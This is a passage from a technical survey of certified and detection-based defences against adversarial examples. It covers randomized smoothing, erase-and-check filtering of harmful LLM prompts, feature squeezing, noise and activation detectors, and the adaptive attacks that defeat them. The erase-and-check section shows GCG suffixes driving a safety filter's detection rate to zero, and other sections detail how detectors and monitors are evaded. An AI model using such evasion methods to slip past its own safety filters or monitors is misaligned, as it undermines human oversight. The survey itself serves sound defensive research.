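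Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and treats the pair as C. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. They chose the point in the diffusion process where the noise matches σ and removed all the noise in one step. That point satisfies (1 − α)/α = σ², so α = 0.8 for σ = 0.5. The usual many-step process produced sharper images but added detail that was not in the original, and the classifier did worse. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%, 14 points above the previous best, without any new training.

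Like denoised smoothing, DiffPure uses noise, a purifier and a classifier, and attackers defeated it partly by exploiting the purifier. In denoised smoothing, the purifier is part of C, and the theorem holds for any C, even one that is easy to fool on a single noisy copy of the input.

The diffusion denoiser was less successful at large radii. At radius 3.0, Carlini and colleagues were about seven points behind the best earlier method, probably because a denoiser given a very noisy image can fill it with features of the wrong class. Later work has concentrated on this weakness. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) used steps like those of PGD to find noise that the denoiser handles badly,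 and trained the classifier on the resulting images. The table gives certified accuracy, with each system's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Training on noise, 2019 | Diffusion denoiser, 2022 | Training on denoising errors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 74% (79%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 64% (79%) |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 40% (68%) |
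| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | 29% (68%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% (77%) | 79.3% (91.2%) | 69.6% (75.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43% (66%) | 65.5% (91.2%) | 62.8% (75.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22% (66%) | 35.5% (81.5%) | 46.6% (75.2%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was also smaller than the one in the 2022 column, which was trained on extra images and received some further training on denoised ones.

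Proven accuracy is considerably lower than accuracy measured under attack. At an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best certified figure in the table is 65.5%, while an adversarially trained network has 84.97% under the attacks tried so far. Better attacks may narrow the gap by lowering the second figure, and some of the gap exists because certificates are conservative.

Other recent work adapts the method to each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) predicts a noise level for each input, and the guarantee holds as long as that level is constant in the neighbourhood of the input. On CIFAR-10, at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, its certified accuracy was 16–20% higher in relative terms than that of earlier methods of this type, but it required 60% more computation. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the proof to a denoiser that uses information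 about the image as it works, and improved both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

Some figures from 2026 are much higher but not comparable. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 81.0% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, against 29.2% for the best conventional method, but it measures the radius in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, so its certificates depend on how accurate that approximation is.

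### A mixture of all three families

Randomised smoothing is a form of input modification, but the developer usually has to train C on noisy inputs, which resembles adversarial training. The developer can also train C on attacks. When Salman and colleagues attacked the smoothed classifier during training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 rose from 43% to 57.6%, according to figures collected by Carlini and colleagues. The decision rule resembles output-based detection because it depends on how consistently C labels the noisy copies, and the system abstains if the labels disagree too much.

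Feature squeezing assumes that attacked images are unstable, which an attacker can prevent, whereas smoothing assumes only that the attacker's change has an L2 size below R. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure, including every parameter and σ, and has unlimited computing power and queries. Only the noise drawn for each input has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knew it in advance could search for an image on which that sample was misleading.

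A deployed system receives only x′, not the original x, but it can compute a certified radius around x′. If x lies within that radius, the system would have given x the same label.

### The price of the guarantee

In 2019, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, the 50,000 ImageNet test images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics card, according to *RRISE* (2026). Diffusion models can make certification much slower. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) found that one earlier method took 52 minutes for a single image. Their own network, which denoises and classifies in one pass, needed 85 times less computation to run than the diffusion methods they compared it with, and its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 5.3% higher on average.

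*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the result of the vote, and uses a set of calibration images to correct for that network's errors. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also proposes certificates that take less computation. Their guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs and not for each one. Guarantees based on calibration generally require new inputs to resemble the calibration set, but an attacker can submit images that do not.

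Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images, mostly ones it would have got wrong. However, an attacker can cause more abstentions, even within the certified radius, by moving the image to a point where the vote is almost tied. The theorem guarantees that the winning label stays the same within that radius, but not that a small sample will be enough to identify it.

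The theorem also gives no guarantee beyond the stated L2 distance. According to *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), covering an attacker with an L∞ budget of ε requires a radius of at least ε√n, where n is the number of input values. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that radius is 1.74, and the 2019 system certified only 14% of images even at 1.5. For 4/255 on ImageNet, it is about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

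### Erase-and-check

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) obtains a certificate by deleting tokens instead. Its method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these versions harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

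Suppose an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. One of the shortened versions is then the original prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the system also rejects the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added. The system's detection rate under this attack is therefore guaranteed to be at least the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. The language model Llama 2, instructed to judge whether prompts were harmful, detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small text classifier that they trained for the task, detected all 120 harmful prompts in its test set. Without the erasing, the attack algorithm GCG reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

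The system rejects a prompt if any check flags it, whereas smoothing requires a majority. This gives the system much stronger guarantees, but each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. With d = 20, it still accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The certificate does not cover these acceptance rates, so a filter that flagged every prompt would still have a certified detection rate of 100%.

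Covering more kinds of insertion takes more checks. If the attacker can insert one block of tokens anywhere, the system has to check the prompt with each possible block deleted, which took DistilBERT about 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the system has to check the prompt with each possible combination of tokens deleted. A 30-token prompt with up to six added tokens has 768,212 versions to check. Kumar and colleagues measured an average of 28 seconds per prompt for six scattered tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of GCG's suffixes, but gives no guarantee.

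Even the broadest threat model is narrow, because the attacker may only add tokens to a prompt that the filter already classifies as harmful. All the harmful test prompts came from one public collection, AdvBench, which also supplied training examples for the DistilBERT filter. The certificate does not cover an attacker who paraphrases the request, translates it, spreads it over several messages or adds more than d tokens.

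## Can a change in the model's output reveal an attack?

A transformation such as rounding or smoothing can be useful even if it doesn't restore the right label, because a large change in the classifier's output may be a sign of an attack. Feature squeezing is the best-known detector that relies on this.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, call each transformation a squeezer, because it turns many slightly different images into the same one. Each squeezer gives its own score, from 0 to 2, for the change in the output probabilities. Different squeezers suit different attacks, and the operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so the system uses several and takes the highest score:

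score(x) = max over squeezers T of ‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖₁

The operator sets the alarm threshold by scoring legitimate images and choosing a value that at most 5% of the scores exceed. This requires no examples of attacks, so the threshold doesn't depend on which attacks the operator knows about.

Suppose there are three labels and the threshold is 1.14, about the value that Xu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The network gives one image the probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) before squeezing and (0.88, 0.09, 0.03) after. The score is 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04, so the image passes. The network gives another image (0.05, 0.93, 0.02) before squeezing and (0.80, 0.17, 0.03) after. The score is 0.75 + 0.76 + 0.01 = 1.52, so the system flags it.

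The score is twice the amount of probability that moves between labels, so with a threshold of 1.14, up to 57% of the probability can move without raising an alarm. The predicted label can change within that limit. For example, a shift from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.40, 0.60) scores only 0.4. The threshold has to be this high because the squeezers also disturb legitimate photographs. On CIFAR-10, a 2 by 2 median filter reduced clean accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%. Squeezing hardly affects the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST, where the threshold was only 0.0029.

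### Results against static attacks

Xu and colleagues tested the detector on up to eleven static attacks per dataset. They ran each attack on 100 images and used half of the results for testing. Except in the last row, the table gives the share of successful attacks that the detector flagged. BIM is an early form of PGD without the random start. A range in a cell covers two choices of target label.

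| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |
| Detection rate, all attacks | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5–100% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | 91.1–93.8% | 98.1–100% | 98.2–100% |
| Failed attacks flagged | 20.0% | 22.2% | 25.0% |

The overall detection rates depend on the mix of attacks, and an attacker can pick the one that works best. On CIFAR-10 that would be FGSM, which gets past the detector nearly four times in five. FGSM was also one of the quickest attacks to run, taking 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 225 seconds for Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack.

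BIM may escape detection because it keeps raising the loss for as long as the budget allows, which can carry an image well past the boundary between labels, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attacks tend to stop close to it. This is more likely than Xu and colleagues' suspicion that FGSM and BIM escape because they make larger changes than newer attacks do. Their explanation fits FGSM, but on CIFAR-10, BIM made smaller changes than Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, measured by either L∞ or L2, and the system still flagged only 55% of BIM's images, compared with at least 98% of the L∞ attack's.

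Combining squeezers helped less on photographs than on digits. On MNIST, the best single squeezer had an overall detection rate of 90.3%, and combining squeezers raised it to 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone detected 83.6%, and adding two more squeezers gained less than one percentage point.

An operator who wants to reject fewer than one in 20 legitimate images has to accept a lower detection rate. When Xu and colleagues lowered the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 1.28%, their detector's detection rate fell to 61.88%. This was still higher than the 50.46% that MagNet, the detector that learns what clean images look like, reached at the same false positive rate. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 0.40%, MagNet had the higher detection rate, 95.61% compared with 78.75% for Xu and colleagues' detector.

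The system also flagged 20–25% of attacks that had failed to fool the classifier. Xu and colleagues argue that this matters for online services, because an attacker who needs many attempts may be detected before one succeeds. If each failed attempt has an independent 22% chance of raising an alarm, ten attempts have a 92% chance of raising at least one. But at a 5% false positive rate, a legitimate user who submits ten images has a 40% chance of raising at least one too, so the operator would have to count alarms per account rather than act on the first.

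### An attack with a stable wrong answer

The usual adaptive attack on a detector adds the detection score to the attack's objective as a penalty:

minimise over x′:  L(θ, x′, t) + λ · s(x′),  with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here t is a wrong label and s(x′) is the detection score. The first term is small when the network gives label t a high probability. The weight λ sets how much importance the attack gives to evading the detector. If λ is too small, the result fools the classifier but is detected. If it is too large, the attack barely changes the original image, because that image's score is already low. An attacker can try several values and keep only the images that fool the classifier and evade the detector. If the score involves rounding or random choices, the attacker can use BPDA and EOT to estimate the missing gradients.

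In the three-label example, if the probabilities after squeezing were (0.10, 0.87, 0.03) instead of (0.80, 0.17, 0.03), the score would fall from 1.52 to 0.12.

Warren He and colleagues showed in 2017 that images that fool both a classifier and its detector are easy to find. They attacked a detector that combined rounding with a 2 by 2 median filter. Their optimiser used gradients from two copies of the network, one classifying the image itself and the other the smoothed version, so that both would give a wrong answer. They left rounding out of the gradient calculation. Instead, they started the search from several random points and kept only images whose full detection score, including the rounded version, was below a threshold of 0.3076.

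The attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested. The attacked images had an average score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean ones. Lowering the detector's threshold would therefore not have helped, because it would have rejected typical clean images before typical attacked ones. The average L2 distance between the attacked images and the originals was 0.601, equivalent to changing every value in the image by just under three brightness levels out of 256.

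He et al. also attacked each squeezer separately. Median smoothing gave no protection on CIFAR-10, where the average distance needed to fool the network was 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it. Rounding to three bits raised the distance to 0.945, more than the 0.601 needed to defeat the combined detector. But an image that passes the combined detector with a confident wrong answer must also fool the network after rounding. The attack on rounding alone was therefore probably far from the best available, and the distance actually needed is likely to be smaller.

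### The reply from the designers

He and colleagues had attacked an early version of feature squeezing. Its threshold of 0.3076 was meant for MNIST, and its designers had not yet recommended one for CIFAR-10. In their final 2018 paper, Xu and colleagues ran the same attack against their finished MNIST detector, whose threshold was about a hundred times lower. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label would do, 44% when the target was the next digit, and 24% when the target was the label the network rated least likely. He and colleagues had reported 100% success against the early version. The attack took about 20 seconds per digit, about 60 times as long as a version not designed to evade the detector.

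Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack had no limit on how far it could change a pixel. In the successful cases, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.79 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 turns black into white, and many of the digits were hard to recognise. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded 1% of the time when any wrong label counted and 0% of the time for the two targets.

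The objection about size is fair for MNIST, but the 0–1% figure is weak evidence of robustness. Clipping an attack that was optimised without a limit may destroy changes that a better attack, optimised within the limit as PGD does, would have arranged differently. The reply also covers only MNIST, the dataset that suits squeezing best. The finished CIFAR-10 detector adds a third squeezer, non-local means, which averages similar patches from different parts of the picture. Xu and colleagues did not test this detector adaptively because they had no version of non-local means that worked with the attack software. The detector's threshold of 1.14 is nearly seven times the average score that He and colleagues had achieved on CIFAR-10, so an attack could score well above that average and still go undetected.

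Xu and colleagues then tried to make the MNIST detector unpredictable by drawing the cut-off for rounding at random around 0.5. The attack's three success rates fell from 68%, 44% and 24% to 17%, 16% and 8%. They also tested an attacker who optimises against cut-offs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together, a simple form of EOT. This raised the rates to 47%, 35% and 29%, though with even larger changes to the images. The 29%, for the hardest target, is slightly higher than the 24% without randomness. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that feature squeezing "is not immune to adversarial adaptation".

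### Detectors that add noise

Random noise can take the place of squeezers. In 2019, Kevin Roth, Yannic Kilcher and Thomas Hofmann proposed a detector that measures how noise changes the network's logits. Let a be the label that the network gives the original image, and i any other label. The lead of a over i is

lead(x) = Z(x)ₐ − Z(x)ᵢ

and the detector calculates how much of this lead is lost on average when it adds noise η:

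s(x) = lead(x) − E[ lead(x + η) ]

It rejects the image if the loss is too large for any i. The designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this detector as one of thirteen defences and found that it rejects standard attacks for opposite reasons. Suppose the lead on a typical clean image is 5 and noise reduces it to 4, a loss of 1, and the detector rejects any loss above 2. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary, where the lead might be 0.5 and noise might reduce it to −2. The loss is 2.5, so the detector rejects the image. PGD increases the lead as far as it can, perhaps to 30, which noise reduces to 20. The label stays the same, but the loss is 10, so the detector rejects this image too.

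Roth and colleagues had tested their detector against PGD combined with EOT, which makes the wrong answer more stable under noise but leaves the lead abnormally large. The attack rarely succeeded. Tramèr and colleagues instead aimed for an ordinary lead. They picked a clean image x_t of another class and used PGD to copy its logits:

minimise over x′:  ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the attacked images. A version of the detector that used more computation, with ten kinds of noise and thousands of noisy copies per image, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the same objective over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false positive rate. Hosseini and colleagues had independently found a very similar attack in 2019.

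Shengyuan Hu and colleagues tried to block both ways of evading detection with two tests, also in 2019. Their detector rejects an image if noise changes the output probabilities too much, which is the feature-squeezing score with noise as the squeezer. It also rejects an image if an attack needs too many steps to change its label, since that suggests the image lies unusually far from the boundary. To pass both tests, an adversarial example must be stable under random noise but easy to attack.

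Natural images can be stable in nearly every direction and still be close to a decision boundary in one of them. Tramèr and colleagues looked for misclassified images with both properties. They made a high-confidence adversarial example and then searched along the straight line between it and the original. If a point was too far from the boundary, they moved closer, and if noise changed the classifier's answer, they moved farther away. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 with no detections, and to below 1% on ImageNet.

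Zhuolin Yang and colleagues (2019) applied the same idea to speech. They transcribed the first part of a recording separately and compared the result with the first part of the full transcript, because an attack designed for the full recording often fails when the recording is cut. Their three adaptive attacks had little success, even with no limit on the changes to the sound. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the tests were flawed, because an unlimited attacker can simply replace the recording. They trained their own attack to produce the target sentence from the whole recording and the matching opening words from the shortened one. It succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 against an undefended system.

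### When a penalty is not enough

Hu and colleagues had also attacked their own detector, using an objective that summed four terms. One term rewarded a wrong answer, one rewarded stability under noise, and two rewarded closeness to the boundary. The attack rarely succeeded, but Tramèr and colleagues doubted that any optimiser could satisfy all four terms at once, and suspected that the first would outweigh the others. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this problem in their own attacks, because copying the logits of a clean image replaces the sum with a single goal, and the search along a line needs no combined objective.

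An attack's objective can also include conditions that the attacker doesn't need to meet. Xuwang Yin and colleagues (2020) built a defence with a separate detector for each label. Only the predicted label's detector can reject the image. When they attacked the defence, they tried to get the image past whichever detector, other than the true label's, was easiest to pass, even if it wasn't the predicted label's. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target label, made the classifier predict it, and then tried to get the image past that label's detector alone. Their attack, repeated for every possible target, reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

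A failed penalty attack is therefore poor evidence that a detector is robust, because the optimiser may have missed an image that would have worked. AutoAttack partly checks for this in classifiers, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that such tools can't be applied directly to many detectors. Designers have to write their own attacks, and have little incentive to make them strong. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defences in this study replied, and all twelve accepted that the new attacks worked.

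### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose detectors that rely on unstable outputs. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) describes one that slides a mask across the image, classifies each masked copy, and flags the image if the network's confidence varies too much. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes adding noise to medical scans and measuring the change in the prediction. It argues that the method resists adaptive attacks to the extent that attacks that survive noise are hard to make, but the attacks on the detectors of Roth and Hu suggest that making them is not very hard.

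Feature squeezing now serves mainly as a baseline. *KoALA* (2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255 and found low detection rates for FGSM and Carlini and Wagner's attack. Xu and colleagues had detected nearly all images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, so even the results against static attacks depend heavily on the experimental set-up. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes feature squeezing and similar detectors as heuristics that adaptive attackers "routinely" bypass.

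Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, explain when such a detector can work. They apply six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, extra brightness, extra contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. The score combines how often the predicted label stays the same with how much the network's confidence changes.

They prove that a change can alter the label only if it moves the logits far enough. Let γ be the lead of the predicted label over its closest rival, and Δ the vector of changes in the logits. To lose its place, the predicted label has to fall by some amount p and a rival has to rise by some amount q, with p + q at least γ. Since p + q is never more than √2 · √(p² + q²), the label is safe whenever

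γ > √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

If the logits move by 3, for example, any lead above 4.24 is enough to keep the label unchanged. An attacker can therefore defeat a check on labels by making the network confident enough in the wrong answer. Checking confidence alone doesn't solve this problem. Kalita and Singh measured how often a randomly chosen attacked image looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. With PGD at 2/255, the result was 0.83 for their score but only 0.37 for the network's plain confidence, because PGD had made the network more confident in its wrong answers than it usually was in its answers to clean images.

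That PGD attack did not account for the detector. Kalita and Singh also ran an adaptive attack on four networks, using the penalty form with weights of 0, 1 and 5, and passing gradients through JPEG compression with BPDA. An attacker who penalised instability could evade the detector, but with a much lower attack success rate. Some of that drop may reflect a real difficulty in evading the detector, but the attack took only 20 steps per image and tried only two weights above zero, so a more thorough attack would probably do better. The detector also needs seven runs of the network for each image, and in practice classification took 8 to 15 times as long.

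The detector by Gao and colleagues, which compares the final model with copies saved during training, has some of the best published results against static attacks. It detected more than 97% of them on images, sound and text, with a false positive rate of 1%. The adaptive test was much narrower. They gave the attacker all the saved copies and added a penalty with a fixed weight of 1. Only 3.3% of the attacks then fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 95.2% of those that did.

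The low success rate probably reflects a weak attack more than a strong detector. Gao and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 and used FGSM, which was designed to take a single step and is poorly suited to fooling the classifier and evading the detector at once. Their penalty also required the attacked image to produce the same curve across the saved copies as its original. An attacked image only needs a natural-looking curve to pass the detector, and it might be far easier to copy the curve of a clean image from the target class, as Tramèr and colleagues did with logits.

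The most demanding recent test is by Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's label a low probability. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and trains on attacks designed to fool both networks, so the method borrows from adversarial training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then attacked the finished system with full knowledge of both networks. The table gives the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector. The verifier's false positive rates were 5.1–5.6%. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and STL-10 contains larger photographs than CIFAR-10.

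| Detector and attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the classifier's confidence, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Verifier, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 budget of 3.0 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The verifier's results changed little when the attacker switched to other algorithms with the same L∞ budget. Nearly all of its robustness comes from training on attacks that target the detector. In one CIFAR-10 run, leaving out that training raised the share of attacks that got through from 53.8% to 99.8%. Without it, a randomly chosen attacked image looked more suspicious than a clean one less than 1% of the time. He and colleagues' attack on feature squeezing also produced images that looked more normal than clean ones.

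The verifier also shares the main weakness of adversarial training, since it was trained only on L∞ attacks. The L2 attack on CIFAR-10 was also larger than those attacks. Its budget of 3.0, spread evenly, changes every value by about 14/255. An STL-10 image has nine times as many pixels, so the same budget allows a smaller change to each, which may be why the verifier did better there.

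## What does monitoring internal activations add?

Jonas and Evans moved the feature-squeezing comparison from the output to the hidden layers, using the score

score(x) = (1/n) · Σₗ d( hₗ(x), hₗ(T(x)) )

Here n is the number of layers, hₗ(x) is the list of activations at layer l, and T(x) is the simplified image. The distance d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

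Detection rose from 12%, for the best single squeezer, to 98% in a test against a static FGSM attack on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack's perturbation budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual 8/255.

An attacked image is nearly identical to its original, but the network gives the two different labels, so their activations must move apart somewhere inside the network. Jonas and Evans looked at activations for this reason, and confirmed it by measuring the distance between them at each layer. The distance increased through the network and was larger than the distance between an original and a randomly altered copy.

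An operator never has the original image, so the detector compares the attacked image with a simplified copy of it. The argument about growth does not apply to these two images. If the network gives both the same wrong label, their activations need not differ much at any layer. The score is also an average, so an attacker can offset a large difference at one layer with small differences at others.

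Like output-based detection, activation monitoring leaves the model unchanged and rejects inputs at run time. It can use more data, because a network that outputs ten probabilities computes thousands of activations to produce them. Many monitors also need only one run of the network. But monitoring relies on the additional assumption that an attacker cannot produce a wrong answer and normal-looking activations at the same time.

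### Four ways to recognise unusual activations

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, 2017) trained a classifier in the ordinary way and made one adversarial example from each training image. They then froze the classifier, attached a small detector network to one of its layers, and trained the detector to separate the clean images from the attacked ones.

On an equal mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. For most attacks it worked best in the middle of the network, where the layers have extracted some abstract features but still have the full spatial resolution. Detectors trained on small changes also recognised larger ones, but those trained on larger changes did poorly on small ones.

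Metzen and colleagues suggested that detection worked because each attack algorithm produces a consistent kind of change out of many possible ones. If so, the detector learns to recognise the changes typical of an algorithm, and an attacker who makes a different kind may escape detection. They tested this with an attack whose steps combined the gradients of the classifier and the detector. With a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on evading the detector, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier still misclassified more than 70% of images. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 1/255.

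They then retrained the detector on fresh attacks of this kind, much as in adversarial training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% whatever weight the attacker chose.

**Kernel density.** Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, objected that a detector trained on known attacks may miss new ones. They proposed measuring how close an image's activations lie to those of training images with the same label. If the network gives x the label t, the density is

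K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ exp( −‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / b² ), summed over every training image s in Xₜ

where Xₜ is the set of training images with label t, h(x) is the list of activations in the last hidden layer, and b sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. Suppose b is 1 and there are three training images. If x lies at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them, its density is 0.50. At distances of 2, 2 and 2.5, it is only 0.01, and the detector would flag the image.

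The method assumes that natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of possible images, and that adversarial examples lie off it. When Feinman and colleagues tracked an iterative attack on MNIST, the density for the right label fell with each step while that for the wrong label rose. They expected attacked images to move towards the wrong class's surface without reaching it, but the method doesn't stop an attacker from continuing until the density looks normal.

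They combined this density with a measure of how much the network's output varies under dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units. That second measure is a form of output-based detection.

**Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).** *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) argued that density can miss attacks. In its example, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same density, but their neighbours are arranged differently. LID estimates how many dimensions the neighbours spread into from how quickly their number grows with the search radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours if the points lie along a line, multiplies it by four on a flat surface, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. In the example, LID was about 1.5 for the normal point and 4.4 for the adversarial one.

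Ma and colleagues expected an adversarial example to have neighbours from several classes, which together spread into more dimensions than one class does. Their detector works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, which can be as small as 100.
2. At each layer, measure the distances from the new image's activations to its nearest neighbours in the batch.
3. Estimate the dimension at each layer from those distances.
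4. Give the estimates to a simple classifier trained on clean, noisy and attacked images.

They presented this as a proof of concept and used attacks with default settings. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID was ineffective on adversarial examples built against a different network. The high-confidence attack by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also defeated LID.

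**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an image's activations lie from the average for the nearest class, taking account of how much each activation normally varies:

M(x) = max over classes c of −( h(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( h(x) − μ_c )

μ_c is the average list of activations for class c. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary around their class averages and how they vary together. Suppose two activations vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A deviation of 2 in the first adds (2/2)² = 1 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16. A score far below zero means that the image resembles no class.

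Lee and colleagues computed M at several layers. Before computing it, they changed the image slightly in the direction that raised the score, because this separated normal and abnormal images better. They then added the scores from the layers, using weights learned from clean and attacked images.

The table gives their results for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each figure is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 50%. The kernel-density detector here also used the network's confidence.

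| Detector | Attacks used to train it | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Same as in the test | 81.2% | 82.3% | 81.1% | 55.9% |
| Kernel density | FGSM only | 83.5% | 16.2% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| LID | Same as in the test | 99.7% | 96.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% |
| LID | FGSM only | 99.7% | 95.4% | 71.9% | 77.5% |
| Mahalanobis | Same as in the test | 99.9% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 95.8% |
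| Mahalanobis | FGSM only | 99.9% | 98.9% | 78.1% | 93.9% |

The Mahalanobis detector did best throughout, and it recognised most attacks even when trained only on FGSM. The kernel-density detector trained on FGSM usually ranked BIM images as less suspicious than clean ones. BIM pushes images deep into the wrong class, so it can raise their density even though it is not designed to evade the detector.

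All these attacks were static, but the Mahalanobis distance is still a standard score. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses it on a language model's activations to flag jailbreak prompts.

### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences from seven papers. Only three used hidden activations: the detector network of Metzen and colleagues, kernel density, and a method by Xin Li and Fuxin Li. Comparing these three with the other seven shows whether using the hidden layers gave any advantage.

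Each defence was tested against as many as three kinds of attacker: a static attacker, an adaptive attacker who had the detector's parameters, and an adaptive attacker who knew how the detector had been trained but had to build a substitute from other data.

For the attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner treated "detected" as one more label. If the classifier has N labels with logits Z(x)ᵢ, and the detector's score D(x) is above zero when it flags an image, they defined a combined classifier G:

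G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary label i

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = ( D(x) + 1 ) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the label "detected", where n = N

Suppose the largest ordinary logit is 8. If D(x) is 0.5, the "detected" logit is 12 and G returns "detected". If D(x) is −0.5, that logit is 4 and G returns the ordinary label. So an attacker who makes G return a chosen wrong label has both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. The attacker can use an existing attack on G unmodified. The formula also keeps the extra logit on a similar scale to the others, which matters because the optimiser fails if one part of its objective is far larger than another.

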